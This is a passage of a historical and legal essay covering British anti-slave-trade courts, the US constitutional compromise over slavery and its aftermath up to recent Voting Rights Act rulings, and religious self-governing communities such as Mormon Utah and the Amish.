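### People freed and people still shipped

The mixed courts freed nearly 80,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the total freed by all British patrols at about 150,000, from some 1,600 captured ships. It calls the patrols "at best only modestly successful" until Brazil changed its law. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850, a total of 2.1 million. The navy thus freed roughly one person for every fourteen shipped in those years.

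These figures leave out people whom traders never shipped. The mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships with no slaves on board. At a typical 400 captives each, those ships could have carried 90,000 people, though some of those people may have crossed on other vessels. Slave prices in the Americas also rose. However, some witnesses told Parliament that the patrols had led traders to pack captives more tightly.

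Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with about 80 percent of the work of eventually ending the trade, but this includes the bans that Brazil and Cuba enforced under British pressure. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and rethink the alternatives, but should not expect those to be easy either.

Freedom also meant different things in different ports. The 65,000 people freed at Freetown mostly lived as ordinary labourers in the colony. In Cuba and Brazil, officials hired out freed Africans as apprentices for term after term, and Palmerston called them "virtually slaves". One woman freed by the Havana court ended up on a sugar plantation. When her daughter was in danger of being sold, she hid the girl with friends, and the authorities imprisoned her for not revealing where. The British consul eventually obtained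 certificates of freedom for both.

### Were these human rights courts?

Martinez argues that the mixed courts were the first international human rights courts. They were permanent, had judges from different countries, and applied international law for a humanitarian purpose. They also protected people who were citizens of neither treaty partner, on the ground that nobody should be treated this way. She developed the argument in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law* (2012), which drew two prominent critics.

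Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, questioned how far abolitionists relied on rights. He searched a 400-page collection of their pamphlets and found 28 uses of "rights" and none of "human rights". He also thought Martinez gave the courts too much credit for ending the trade. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *Of Deserts and Promised Lands* in The Nation, accused her of assuming that Britain acted from pure benevolence, when policing the seas served its interests among rival empires. Moyn dates human rights in the modern sense to the 1970s, when a worldwide movement began to invoke them against states from outside.

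Martinez (2013), in *Human Rights and History*, replied that President Jefferson had condemned the trade as "violations of human rights" in 1806, and that she had never claimed the courts were the main reason it ended. She argued that the treaties helped with a prisoners' dilemma, since any country that gave up the trade alone would have lost business to its rivals. She accepted that British motives were mixed, but pointed to thousands of pages of private letters in which captains, judges and officials expressed disgust at the trade. She found it implausible that all of them were unknowingly serving the empire.

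She has the stronger argument about motives, and Kaufmann and Pape's figures support it. The description of the courts is harder to defend. The captor and the ship's owner argued the case while the captives waited, often still on board and often dying. The courts could award an owner damages for a wrongful seizure, but could give captives only their release. The legal scholar Jocelyn Getgen Kestenbaum argues that the law of abolition marginalised the rights of enslaved people while consolidating empire, and the courts' procedure fits the first half of that claim. The courts enforced one minimal right, the right not to be shipped as a slave, on behalf of people who could not bring a claim themselves.

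### Anti-slavery and the conquest of Africa

Foreign governments suspected from the start that Britain wanted control of the seas. The American diplomat John Quincy Adams called its request for the right to search ships "barefaced and impudent". Kaufmann and Pape find little sign that Britain profited from the campaign. For most of the period, its West African naval bases had almost no use except suppressing the slave trade, and they regard Lagos, acquired in 1861, as the first base with real economic promise.

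African rulers had more reason to worry than Americans did. In 1840 a British captain landed at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, to rescue a kidnapped woman and her child. He persuaded the local chief to sign a treaty against the slave trade and to help burn the Spanish traders' storehouses. Other officers followed his example. In 1848 a member of Parliament asked one of them why such a treaty was worth having if chiefs signed only after warships had ruined the trade. "Because you can enforce it," he answered. The navy drove out the ruler of Lagos in 1851, and Britain annexed the town ten years later, citing the suppression of the slave trade as a reason.

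The principle behind these actions had no obvious limit. Another questioner asked Palmerston whether a country that had abolished the death penalty could rightly press others to do the same. Palmerston said it could, by the means Britain had used against the slave trade. The modern law on the use of force is much stricter.

By the 1880s European governments were presenting conquest as the way to end slavery. In July 1890, at a conference in Brussels, they signed a general act against the African slave trade. Its first article listed colonial administration, fortified stations and railways among the best ways to stop slave raiding in the interior. King Leopold II of Belgium had already used anti-slavery language to win recognition for his personal rule over the Congo, and the conference let him charge import duties there.

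Leopold's troops defeated the Swahili-Arab slave traders of the eastern Congo between 1892 and 1894. But in the same decade, his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect rubber, took their families hostage, and killed or mutilated people who collected too little. Historians disagree about the death toll, but many estimate that the population fell by millions. Roger Casement, a British consul, documented the abuses in a 1904 report, and an international campaign pushed the Belgian state to take the colony from Leopold in 1908.

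## Slavery in the United States and the constitutional rights that followed

In 1787 delegates met in Philadelphia to write a constitution for thirteen American states that disagreed about slavery. Pennsylvania and several New England states had begun to abolish it, while planters in the South depended on it. The delegates left the matter to each state, much as the Peace of Augsburg had left religion to each prince. The country's nearly 700,000 enslaved people had no say in the decision. Britain could attack the slave trade at sea, but Americans had to live with slavery inside a single federation. Their compromise held until civil war broke out in 1861. After the war, the victors amended the Constitution to give everyone rights that no state could lawfully take away.

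### The bargain of 1787

The delegates who wrote the Constitution kept the word "slave" out of it. Their longest argument about slavery was over seats in the House of Representatives, which each state receives in proportion to its population. Southern delegates wanted to count the people they enslaved, and many northerners objected. The convention agreed to add three-fifths of "all other Persons," meaning enslaved people, to the free population. In 1860, South Carolina had about 301,000 free residents and 402,000 enslaved ones. It counted as about 543,000 people, which gave its voters the weight of a free population 80 percent larger. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania complained at the convention that a Georgian who went to Africa and carried people off into slavery would gain more votes than a northerner who was horrified by the practice.

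Another clause barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808. New England delegates accepted it in return for Congress's power to regulate shipping by simple majority. South Carolina reopened its slave trade in 1803, and ships landed about 40,000 captives there before a federal ban took effect on 1 January 1808.

The Constitution's fugitive clause required that anyone "held to Service or Labour" in one state who escaped into another "be delivered up" to the owner, though it did not specify who had to deliver them. The Peace of Augsburg had at least allowed dissenters to leave, but the clause denied enslaved Americans any equivalent right, because the law of the state they had fled still bound them in every other state. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, one of South Carolina's delegates, told his legislature that slaveholders had gained "a right we had not before".

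Nothing in the Constitution limited what a state could do to the people enslaved there. The states ratified the Bill of Rights in 1791, but the Supreme Court held in 1833 that it restrained only the federal government.

### People who crossed the border

Leaving slavery to the states could settle the dispute only for people who stayed in one state. Margaret Morgan left Maryland for Pennsylvania in 1832. Maryland law treated her as the slave of Margaret Ashmore, whose agent, Edward Prigg, came for her in 1837. An 1826 Pennsylvania law, passed to stop slave catchers from kidnapping free Black people, required Prigg to obtain a certificate before he took anyone away. According to vLex's *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, a magistrate refused to issue one, and Prigg took Morgan and her children to Maryland anyway. At least one of the children had been born in Pennsylvania. A Pennsylvania court convicted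 Prigg of kidnapping.

Maryland and Pennsylvania then cooperated to get a ruling from the Supreme Court in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*. Morgan was not a party. In 1842 the justices reversed the conviction by eight votes to one. Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the main opinion, held that states could not add requirements to the federal law on fugitive slaves. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* highlights his most remarkable holding, that slave catchers did not need to go to court if the capture was "peaceful". Pennsylvania therefore could not require a hearing to determine whether a captive was legally free.

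Story detested slavery, but he justified the decision by calling the fugitive clause a "fundamental article" without which the Union could not have formed. vLex doubts that the clause was essential, because the delegates added it late in the convention. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, the Supreme Court decides Prigg v. Pennsylvania* quotes the legal historian H. Robert Baker, who reads Story more sympathetically. Baker says Story protected the slaveholders' claims but treated slavery as a product of local law rather than a natural right, a distinction that did not help Morgan.

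But Story's opinion also held that returning fugitives was a federal duty, so states did not have to help. In response, Massachusetts passed a law in 1843 that forbade its officials to take part in captures and closed its jails to slave catchers. Pennsylvania and other states passed similar "personal liberty laws". The federal government had few officers in the North, so these laws made recapture much harder.

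Southern congressmen demanded a stronger law and obtained the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Federal commissioners decided who was a fugitive, without a jury and without hearing the accused person's testimony. A commissioner earned $10 for handing someone over and $5 for setting someone free, as Last Best Hope of Earth's *The Fugitive Slave* (2016) recounts. Supporters said the higher fee paid for extra paperwork. The act fined marshals $1,000 for refusing to serve a warrant, according to the University of Groningen's *Excerpts from The Fugitive Slave Act 1850*. If a captive escaped, the marshal could owe the owner the full value of the person's labour. Officers could summon bystanders to help, and the act "commanded" all good citizens to assist.

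The act changed what toleration required of northerners. A Bostonian could think slavery in Georgia wrong and leave it alone, but now an officer could order him to help catch a fugitive in his own street. At Christiana, Pennsylvania, in 1851, Black residents fought off a Maryland slaveholder, who died in the fight. Prosecutors charged a white miller, Castner Hanway, with treason, largely because he had refused to help the marshal. The jury acquitted him within minutes. In 1854 President Franklin Pierce used soldiers and marines to send one man, Anthony Burns, from Boston back to Virginia. A conservative Boston businessman wrote that he and his friends "waked up stark mad Abolitionists".

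The 1860 census recorded only 803 escapes in the previous year among nearly four million enslaved people, and even if it missed most of them, the slaveholders' losses were slight. Southern politicians cared more about whether the free states would keep their side of the bargain. When South Carolina left the Union in December 1860, its official explanation listed northern states that had obstructed the return of fugitives. The usual positions on states' rights were reversed. Southern leaders wanted federal force, while Wisconsin's highest court declared the 1850 act void until the Supreme Court overruled it in 1859. American states now have comparable disputes over residents who cross state lines for abortions.

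### New land reopened the bargain

The United States more than tripled in area between 1800 and 1860, and the Constitution had no clear rule on slavery in the new land. Each new state added two senators. The North's population grew faster, so the South's share of House seats shrank, and Southerners relied on slave states having as many senators as free states to block laws against slavery. A decision about slavery in a thinly settled territory could therefore affect the security of slaveholders a thousand miles away.

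| Year | Decision | Rule for slavery in new land |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | Missouri Compromise | Missouri joined as a slave state and Maine as a free one. Congress banned slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′. |
| 1850 | Compromise of 1850 | California joined as a free state. Congress left slavery open in the Utah and New Mexico territories. |
| 1854 | Kansas–Nebraska Act | Congress repealed the 1820 ban and let settlers decide. |
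| 1857 | *Dred Scott v. Sandford* | The Supreme Court denied that Congress could ban slavery in any territory. |

The 1820 Missouri line worked for a generation because both sides knew in advance what they would get. But it covered only land the country already owned, not the vast area later added by the annexation of Texas and the war with Mexico. It was also an ordinary law that Congress could repeal by majority vote, whereas the German princes of 1648 could not change their reference date without the other side's consent. Congress repealed the line in 1854, when Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois gave it up to win the southern votes he needed to organise the territory west of Missouri.

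Douglas hoped that letting settlers decide on slavery would take the quarrel out of Congress, but it gave each side a reason to send settlers and guns. A census early in 1855 found 2,905 eligible voters in Kansas, but 6,307 people voted in the legislative election a month later, because armed men had crossed from Missouri to vote. The legislature they elected made it a crime to deny the right to own slaves in Kansas. Free-state settlers set up a rival government, and the two sides fought for years. Local self-determination works badly as a way to resolve a dispute when there is no agreement on who counts as a local.

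Dred Scott sued for his freedom because he had lived with his owner, an army surgeon, in Illinois and in territory where the Missouri Compromise banned slavery. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black Americans, even free ones, could not be citizens and so could not sue in federal court. He added that a ban on slavery in the territories took away slaveholders' property without due process of law. Justice Benjamin Curtis answered in dissent that free Black men had been able to vote in five of the states that ratified the Constitution.

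Taney's opinion meant that Congress could no longer bargain over slavery in the territories. It also ruled out the main policy of the Republican Party, which northerners had founded in 1854 to keep slavery out of them. Abraham Lincoln, a Republican lawyer from Illinois, warned that another such decision might stop the free states from excluding slavery. His warning was speculative, but a case already on appeal could have raised the question. New York judges had freed eight enslaved people whom a Virginia couple brought through the city in 1852 while changing ships.

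### Garrison, Douglass and Lincoln

William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* in Boston, called the Constitution "a covenant with death" and publicly burned a copy on 4 July 1854. He believed that the North had secured the union by agreeing to return fugitive slaves and put down slave revolts, and that no benefit to the parties could justify a bargain that harmed people outside it. He wanted the free states to secede, which would have ended their duty to return fugitives, and he expected slavery to collapse without northern support.

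Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, began as Garrison's ally but changed his mind in 1851, holding that judges should read the Constitution by its words and stated purposes, whatever its framers had privately intended. The text did not mention slaves, and the fugitive clause covered people from whom labour was "due". Douglass argued that this fitted apprentices but not slaves, who could owe nothing because they could make no contract. Even the three-fifths clause penalised slave states, he argued in Glasgow in 1860, because a state that freed its slaves would gain representation.

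Garrison's reading of the Constitution is stronger as history. Pinckney knew he had won protections for slavery, and courts had enforced them for decades. But Douglass had the better answer about what to do. Disunion would have cleared northern consciences while leaving four million people enslaved. He compared it to jumping off a pirate ship into a boat to avoid sharing the guilt, leaving the prisoners aboard. His reading also gave opponents of slavery a reason to seek federal power instead of renouncing it.

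Lincoln took a position closer to toleration in Forst's sense. He thought slavery wrong, accepted that the Constitution protected it in the states that had it, and refused to let it spread. He also accepted the fugitive clause, though he wrote to a slaveholding friend in 1855 that he hated to see people hunted down, "but I bite my lip and keep quiet". In his inaugural address in March 1861, he repeated that he had no purpose to interfere with slavery in the states. He also said he had no objection to an amendment, which Congress had just passed, that would have barred federal interference with it forever. If enough states had ratified it, the amendment would have been an attempt to lock in slavery at the expense of enslaved people, who had not consented to it.

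Seven states had already left by then, and four more followed. Slavery faced little immediate legal danger in these states, because an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states and the fifteen slave states could have blocked abolition until the Union had sixty members. But Lincoln had also said that confining slavery would put it on a course to "ultimate extinction", and his election without any electoral votes from the South showed slaveholders that they could no longer control the presidency. They feared that federal appointments and antislavery propaganda would weaken slavery long before any amendment. This resembles Powell's commitment problem, because the Republicans could promise restraint in 1861 but could not bind the stronger party they expected to become.

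A last attempt at compromise failed over slavery in the territories. Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky proposed to extend the Missouri line to the Pacific and protect slavery south of it, including in land the country acquired later. Lincoln refused, predicting that the South would soon demand Cuba. He would tolerate slavery where it already existed, but a rule covering future land would have rewarded conquest.

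### The cost of the war

The Civil War's death toll is hard to establish because Confederate records are incomplete. *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at 698,000 (range about 647,000 to 749,000). The paper compares the death rates of native-born white men of military age and women of the same ages between the 1860 and 1870 censuses, then subtracts the usual difference in the decades before and after. This gives about 496,000 extra male deaths. To reach the total, the paper corrects for people the 1860 census missed, assumes that foreign-born white men died at the same rate as native-born white men, and adds the deaths of 36,000 Black Union soldiers.

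The traditional figure of 618,000 rested on a rough count of Confederate soldiers. The historian J. David Hacker's 2011 estimate of about 750,000 used a similar comparison but drew on only a 1 percent sample of the census. Using the full records roughly halves the uncertainty. The method uses women as the peacetime baseline, so it will miss some deaths if the war also killed many women. It also includes no estimate for Black civilians, many of whom died of disease in refugee camps.

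The losses were very uneven. Barceló and colleagues find that about 13 percent of native-born white males aged 5 to 44 in eight core Confederate states died, compared with 5 percent in the long-settled North.

Lincoln tried to buy emancipation, as Britain had done. In March 1862 he calculated that 87 days of war spending would pay for every slave in the four loyal slave states and the capital, at $400 each. Most of those states' congressmen turned him down that July. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people escaped to the Union army, and Congress forbade the army to return them. Their escapes helped make the bargain of 1787, in which they had no say, unworkable. Lincoln declared slaves in rebel-held areas free from January 1863, and about 180,000 Black men joined the Union army.

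The constitutional settlement of 1787 was a modus vivendi by Rawls's test. The Republicans had promised to tolerate slavery in the South, but they attacked it within two years of gaining the power to do so, although the slave states had broken the Union first. Hardly anyone now regrets this, and a more durable settlement would have been worse for the people it excluded.

### A floor for every state

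Congress and the states adopted three amendments between 1865 and 1870. The Thirteenth abolished slavery, except as punishment for a crime. Southern legislatures quickly tried to limit its effect by passing "black codes" that let officials arrest unemployed Black people and hire them out to planters.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, made everyone born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, which overturned Taney's ruling in *Dred Scott*. It barred states from denying anyone due process or the equal protection of the laws. After abolition, former slaves counted as whole persons in apportioning House seats, so the defeated South stood to gain seats even if it let none of them vote. The amendment therefore reduced the representation of any state that denied the vote to adult male citizens. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, prohibited racial discrimination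 in voting.

All three amendments gave Congress power to enforce them, which reversed the design of 1787. States kept most of their authority, but they now owed their own residents a minimum of rights that the federal government could enforce. Congress imposed this minimum on most former Confederate states by requiring them to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before it would readmit their representatives. It also made them let Black men vote for delegates to the conventions that wrote their new state constitutions, so some of the people excluded from the 1787 settlement took part in this one. About 2,000 Black men held public office during this period, known as Reconstruction.

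The federal government used force to protect these rights. In the early 1870s troops arrested hundreds of members of the Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist organisation, and federal prosecutors brought them to trial. But northern voters tired of the expense, and a depression in 1873 gave them other worries. That year a white militia killed scores of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, many of them after they had surrendered. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the only convictions that resulted, partly because the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private persons. President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers protecting the last Republican state governments in the South in 1877.

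### How the floor gave way

The amendments stayed in the Constitution, but judges and state officials made them largely ineffective. In the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. The eight justices in the majority reasoned that Congress could correct the acts of states but not those of private businesses. Justice John Marshall Harlan, a former slaveholder, dissented, arguing that such businesses served a public function under state law. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court also allowed segregation by the states themselves, upholding a Louisiana law that required "equal but separate" railway cars. Harlan was again the only dissenter.

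Southern states took the vote away from Black citizens without mentioning race. They used poll taxes and literacy tests, which local registrars could apply as they pleased, and some states exempted men whose grandfathers had voted. In her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan writes that Louisiana had 130,000 Black registered voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904.

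The Supreme Court would not intervene. When a Black man from Alabama challenged the state's voter registration system in 1903, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if most white people there meant to keep Black people from voting, a court order adding a name to a list would not stop them. He said relief had to come from the state or Congress. A Senate filibuster had killed an 1890 bill for federal supervision of elections, and Congress never applied the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty of lost House seats. White southerners gained more representation from disenfranchisement than their grandfathers had from the three-fifths clause, because the entire Black population now counted toward their states' seats.

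After 1648 Protestant princes could retaliate on behalf of Protestants elsewhere, but Black southerners had no state government with comparable means on their side. Their protection depended on a national majority caring enough to sustain it. About six million Black southerners left the South between 1910 and 1970, and their votes in northern cities gave politicians there a reason to take up civil rights. The migration therefore helped those who stayed behind, though it took half a century.

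### The return of federal enforcement

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Supreme Court unanimously held that segregated public schools violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The ruling alone put few Black children in integrated schools. Governors and school boards resisted, each lawsuit covered only one district, and a decade later only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The share rose to around 90 percent by the early 1970s. Integration accelerated after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let federal officials cut off money to districts that segregated. *Brown* surely encouraged the movement that pressed for that law.

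Congress authorised federal lawsuits against voting discrimination in 1957, 1960 and 1964, but after each defeat states found another way to keep Black citizens from voting. After Alabama police beat marchers at Selma in March 1965, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended literacy tests and sent federal registrars to the counties with the worst discrimination. Under Section 5, places with a history of discrimination had to justify any change to their voting rules and obtain federal approval before using it. Section 2 let victims of voting discrimination anywhere in the country sue. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from under 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967.

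White officials then turned from blocking votes to diluting them. They could split a Black community among several districts, or replace district elections with citywide ones that the white majority would win. In 1980 four justices read Section 2 as covering only deliberate discrimination. Congress amended the section in 1982 to prohibit practices that "result" in minority voters having less opportunity to elect representatives of their choice. The amendment also said that it created no right to proportional representation.

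### The Voting Rights Act after *Callais*

The Supreme Court disabled Section 5 in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), holding that Congress had chosen the places it covered on outdated evidence. On 29 April 2026, in *Callais*, the Court also sharply narrowed Section 2, by six votes to three. Louisiana had one majority-Black congressional district out of six, and a federal court had found that it probably needed a second. The state drew one stretching some 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other voters sued, and the justices held that the new district was unconstitutional racial discrimination.

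Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Congress may enforce a right but not enlarge it. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act therefore applies only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intent. Challengers must offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones. They must also show racial voting patterns that party loyalty cannot explain. Alito pointed to great progress in the South and to the risk that Democrats would present ordinary partisan complaints as racial ones.

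Kagan answered that Congress had considered and rejected an intent test in 1982. She imagined a legislature slicing a compact, 90 percent Black district into six pieces and attaching each to a different white district. If Black residents vote Democratic and white residents vote Republican, the legislature can say it was only helping Republicans, and the Black voters lose. In Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang*, the law professor Pamela Karlan similarly argues that the decision turned Section 2 into a mere restatement of the constitutional ban on purposeful discrimination.

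The majority is right that race and party are hard to separate in the South, but its rule puts the whole burden of separating them on the challengers. Legislators who want to weaken Black voters seldom put that aim in writing, and they can now defend almost any map by saying they drew it for partisan reasons, which is lawful.

A case from Alabama soon showed how much proof might be necessary. In 2023 the Supreme Court had agreed that the state's map probably violated Section 2, and Alabama responded with another map that also had only one majority-Black district. A trial court heard 51 witnesses and found that the state had discriminated on purpose. On 2 June 2026, in *Allen v. Milligan*, the Supreme Court nonetheless let Alabama use the map for that year's elections, holding that the trial court had probably mistaken a legal disagreement for racial hostility. The order was preliminary, and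 three justices dissented.

Private plaintiffs' right to sue under the Voting Rights Act is now in doubt too. NPR's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court covering seven mainly Midwestern states does not let private individuals or groups sue under Section 2, or under the section that lets voters who are disabled or cannot read choose a helper. Private plaintiffs have brought most such cases for decades. If only the attorney general can sue, a minority's protection will depend on which party holds the presidency.

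The Court weakened only part of the Reconstruction settlement. ABC News' *The Supreme Court tackled race, history and the law* (2026) reports that in the same term the Court reaffirmed that the Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to people born in the country, ruling against an executive order by President Donald Trump. The citizenship clause sets a fairly definite rule, so officials have less room to evade it than to evade a ban on discrimination whose violation depends on motive.

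Voters limited the immediate effect of *Callais* in the November midterms. According to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026), the number of Black members of the House will fall from 63 to 60, partly through retirements and campaigns for other offices. The largest drop on record is four, after the 1876 election. Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, kept his Alabama seat on strong Black turnout, although the trial court had predicted that Black voters' preferred candidates would have "zero chance" in the redrawn district. States will draw new maps after the 2030 census.

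## Mormon Utah, the Amish and Santa Clara Pueblo: self-governing communities and the right to leave

In July 1847 the first Mormon settlers reached the valley of the Great Salt Lake, about a thousand miles beyond the American frontier. Mormons belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which Joseph Smith had founded in New York in 1830. Missouri had expelled them, and a mob in Illinois had murdered Smith. His successor, Brigham Young, chose a dry valley in Mexican territory because he thought nobody else would want it, but the United States acquired it the next year. In 1852 the church announced that its men could have several wives, and Congress later spent almost thirty years trying to stop them.

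The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let individual dissenters emigrate. The Mormons emigrated as a whole community, and the majority they left behind followed them. Once the Mormons governed their own territory, their defenders could argue that anyone who disliked polygamy was free to leave. That argument depends on whether people could actually leave, especially women and children born there. The same difficulty arises with the Amish, Hutterite farming colonies and Native American tribes. Courts have treated all of these groups more leniently than Congress treated Utah.

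### Congress against polygamy

The Republican platform of 1856 called polygamy and slavery "twin relics of barbarism". Because Utah was a territory rather than a state, Congress could legislate for it directly. The Morrill Act of 1862 made polygamy a crime in the territories and limited the property a church could own there to $50,000. The University of Utah's *Response to Anti-Polygamy Legislation* explains that President Lincoln had neither the money nor the will to enforce the act during the Civil War. When Brigham Young sent the journalist Thomas Stenhouse to ask Lincoln about his intentions, Lincoln reportedly compared the Mormons to a log on an Illinois farm that was too heavy to move and too wet to burn, so the farmers ploughed around it.

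After the Civil War, Congress had more time for Utah. George Reynolds, Young's secretary, agreed to be the defendant in a test case and argued that his religion made polygamy a duty. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. It held that the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion, denied Congress any power over "mere opinion" but left it free to punish actions that violated "social duties". Otherwise, the justices reasoned, a believer in human sacrifice could claim the same exemption. They also observed that polygamy had "always been odious" to the nations of northern and western Europe. The argument about exemptions would apply to any religion, but the appeal to European custom mostly reflected what the majority was used to.

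Prosecutors still struggled to prove secret weddings. The Edmunds Act of 1882 therefore made it a crime for a man to live with more than one woman as his wife, and barred polygamists from voting, holding office and sitting on juries in polygamy trials. About 1,300 men went to prison. The Edmunds–Tucker Act of 1887 dissolved the church as a legal corporation and let the government seize most of its property. According to MormonWiki's *Edmunds-Tucker Act*, which is sympathetic to the church, the act also replaced local judges with federal appointees. Although harm to children was one of Congress's reasons for banning polygamy, the act barred children born to plural wives more than a year after it passed from inheriting from their fathers.

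The act also took the vote from every woman in Utah, in a polygamous marriage or not. Utah's legislature had given women the vote in 1870, half a century before the country as a whole did. According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Disenfranchisement*, opponents of polygamy turned against women's suffrage in Utah because Mormon women had not used it to abolish the practice. DocsTeach's *Petition from the Missouri Woman Suffrage Association Against the Edmunds-Tucker Bill* gives Congress's argument that plural wives could not vote independently. On that reasoning, Congress would have taken a plural wife's vote for polygamy as a sign of her subjection, so she could not have shown her consent by voting.

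The distinction between belief and action did not hold for long. Idaho required voters to swear that they did not belong to any organisation that taught polygamy, so even Mormons who were not polygamists could not vote. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Davis v. Beason* (1890), reasoning that religious practice must be "subordinate to the criminal laws of the country". In May 1890 it also upheld the seizure of the church's property under the 1887 act. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* describes that act as a law that people now consider a violation of the First Amendment.

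The church could now expect to lose its temples. In September 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, declared that he would obey the marriage laws and advised members to do the same. Congress let Utah become a state in January 1896, on condition that the state's constitution permanently ban polygamy. It later returned the church property it still held. Women in Utah regained the vote with statehood.

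Some leaders kept performing plural marriages in secret until 1904, when the church began to excommunicate people for them. Locke would have expected such outward compliance. But by the middle of the twentieth century most Mormons wanted nothing to do with the small sects that still practised polygamy, which fits Proast's claim that force can change beliefs "at a distance". Mormons could give up polygamy without giving up their church, and they gained statehood in return.

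### Mill's case for leaving Utah alone

John Stuart Mill discussed the Mormons in *On Liberty* in 1859, soon after an American army had marched to Utah to install a new governor. He was answering a writer who had proposed a "civilizade", or crusade for civilisation, against them. Mill disliked polygamy intensely and thought it violated the principle of liberty because it was a "riveting of the chains of one half of the community". But he denied that any community had the right to force another to be civilised. He thought opponents could send missionaries to Utah and argue against Mormon doctrine at home.

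Mill attached conditions to tolerating Mormon polygamy. The Mormons had already left the places where people objected to them, and they were not asking other countries to recognise their marriages. They also had to refrain from attacking their neighbours and allow "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied with their ways. His argument held only as long as "the sufferers by the bad law" did not ask outsiders for help. He thought Mormon women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered ordinary ones, because society taught all women that marriage was the one thing they needed.

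That is a low standard of consent, particularly for Mill, who later compared the legal position of English wives to slavery. He also wrote that the Mormons had been the first to make their land habitable, although Utes, Shoshones and other peoples already lived there. His conditions do not cover children. Elsewhere in the book he excludes children from his principle of liberty and wants the state to compel parents to educate them, but he does not explain who should compel parents in Utah.

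The case against Mill was that many of the people polygamy harmed had not chosen it. At Reynolds's trial the judge told the jury to consider the "innocent victims of this delusion", meaning women and children. Fanny Stenhouse, the wife of the journalist who had visited Lincoln, wrote the best-known insider's account of polygamy. She had joined the church as an adult and agreed to her husband's second marriage because she believed God required it. The couple left the church around 1870, and her books asked American women to help end the practice. By Mill's own test, appeals like hers gave outsiders some reason to act, though he did not say how many sufferers had to ask for help.

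Other women asked Congress not to intervene. The Church Historian's Press describes a meeting of about two thousand people at the Salt Lake Theatre in March 1886, where Mormon women spoke against the prosecutions and the threat to their right to vote. That year Congress paid for a refuge in Salt Lake City for women who wanted to leave polygamous marriages. Few women lived there, and it closed in 1893. This does not necessarily mean that the wives were content, because the refuge at first turned away many applicants under narrow admission rules, and a mother of five might have had good reasons to stay in a marriage she hated.

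Brigham Young granted more than 1,600 divorces as president of the church, mostly to people in plural marriages. But when Ann Eliza Young, one of his own wives, sued him for divorce and support in 1873, the courts eventually denied her alimony because the law had never recognised the marriage. The national majority's refusal to recognise polygamy thus made it more expensive for her to leave.

### The Amish and two years of high school

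The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, whom the German settlements of 1555 and 1648 left out. They live mostly by farming, without cars or televisions, and believe that salvation requires a church community separate from the world. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers in Green County kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a court fined them $5 each. Their lawyer had proposed a compromise that Pennsylvania already used, under which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, but the state superintendent refused it.

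The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that only state interests "of the highest order" could outweigh a genuine claim to religious freedom, and that one or two more years of school would do little for children who were going to live on Amish farms. Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave and would need the schooling. Burger called this "highly speculative". He saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and he thought that those who left would find jobs because of their skills and work habits.

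In separate opinions, two other justices disagreed with him about the evidence. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, noted testimony that many children left the faith. He found the case close and would have decided differently if the Amish had refused all schooling. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, cited the sociologist John Hostetler, who had observed a defection rate of 30 percent in one Pennsylvania church, and another writer who reported rates of up to 50 percent.

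The majority's reasoning also contains a tension. Hostetler testified for the fathers that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community, and the Court relied on this to show how heavily the law burdened their religion. High school could hardly have done that unless it led many children to leave or never join. The Court therefore accepted that those two years affected whether children stayed, but treated their effect on children who might leave as guesswork. Burger saw part of this when he wrote that if the state could "save" children from their parents in this way, it would largely determine their religious future, so either the parents or the state would shape the choice.

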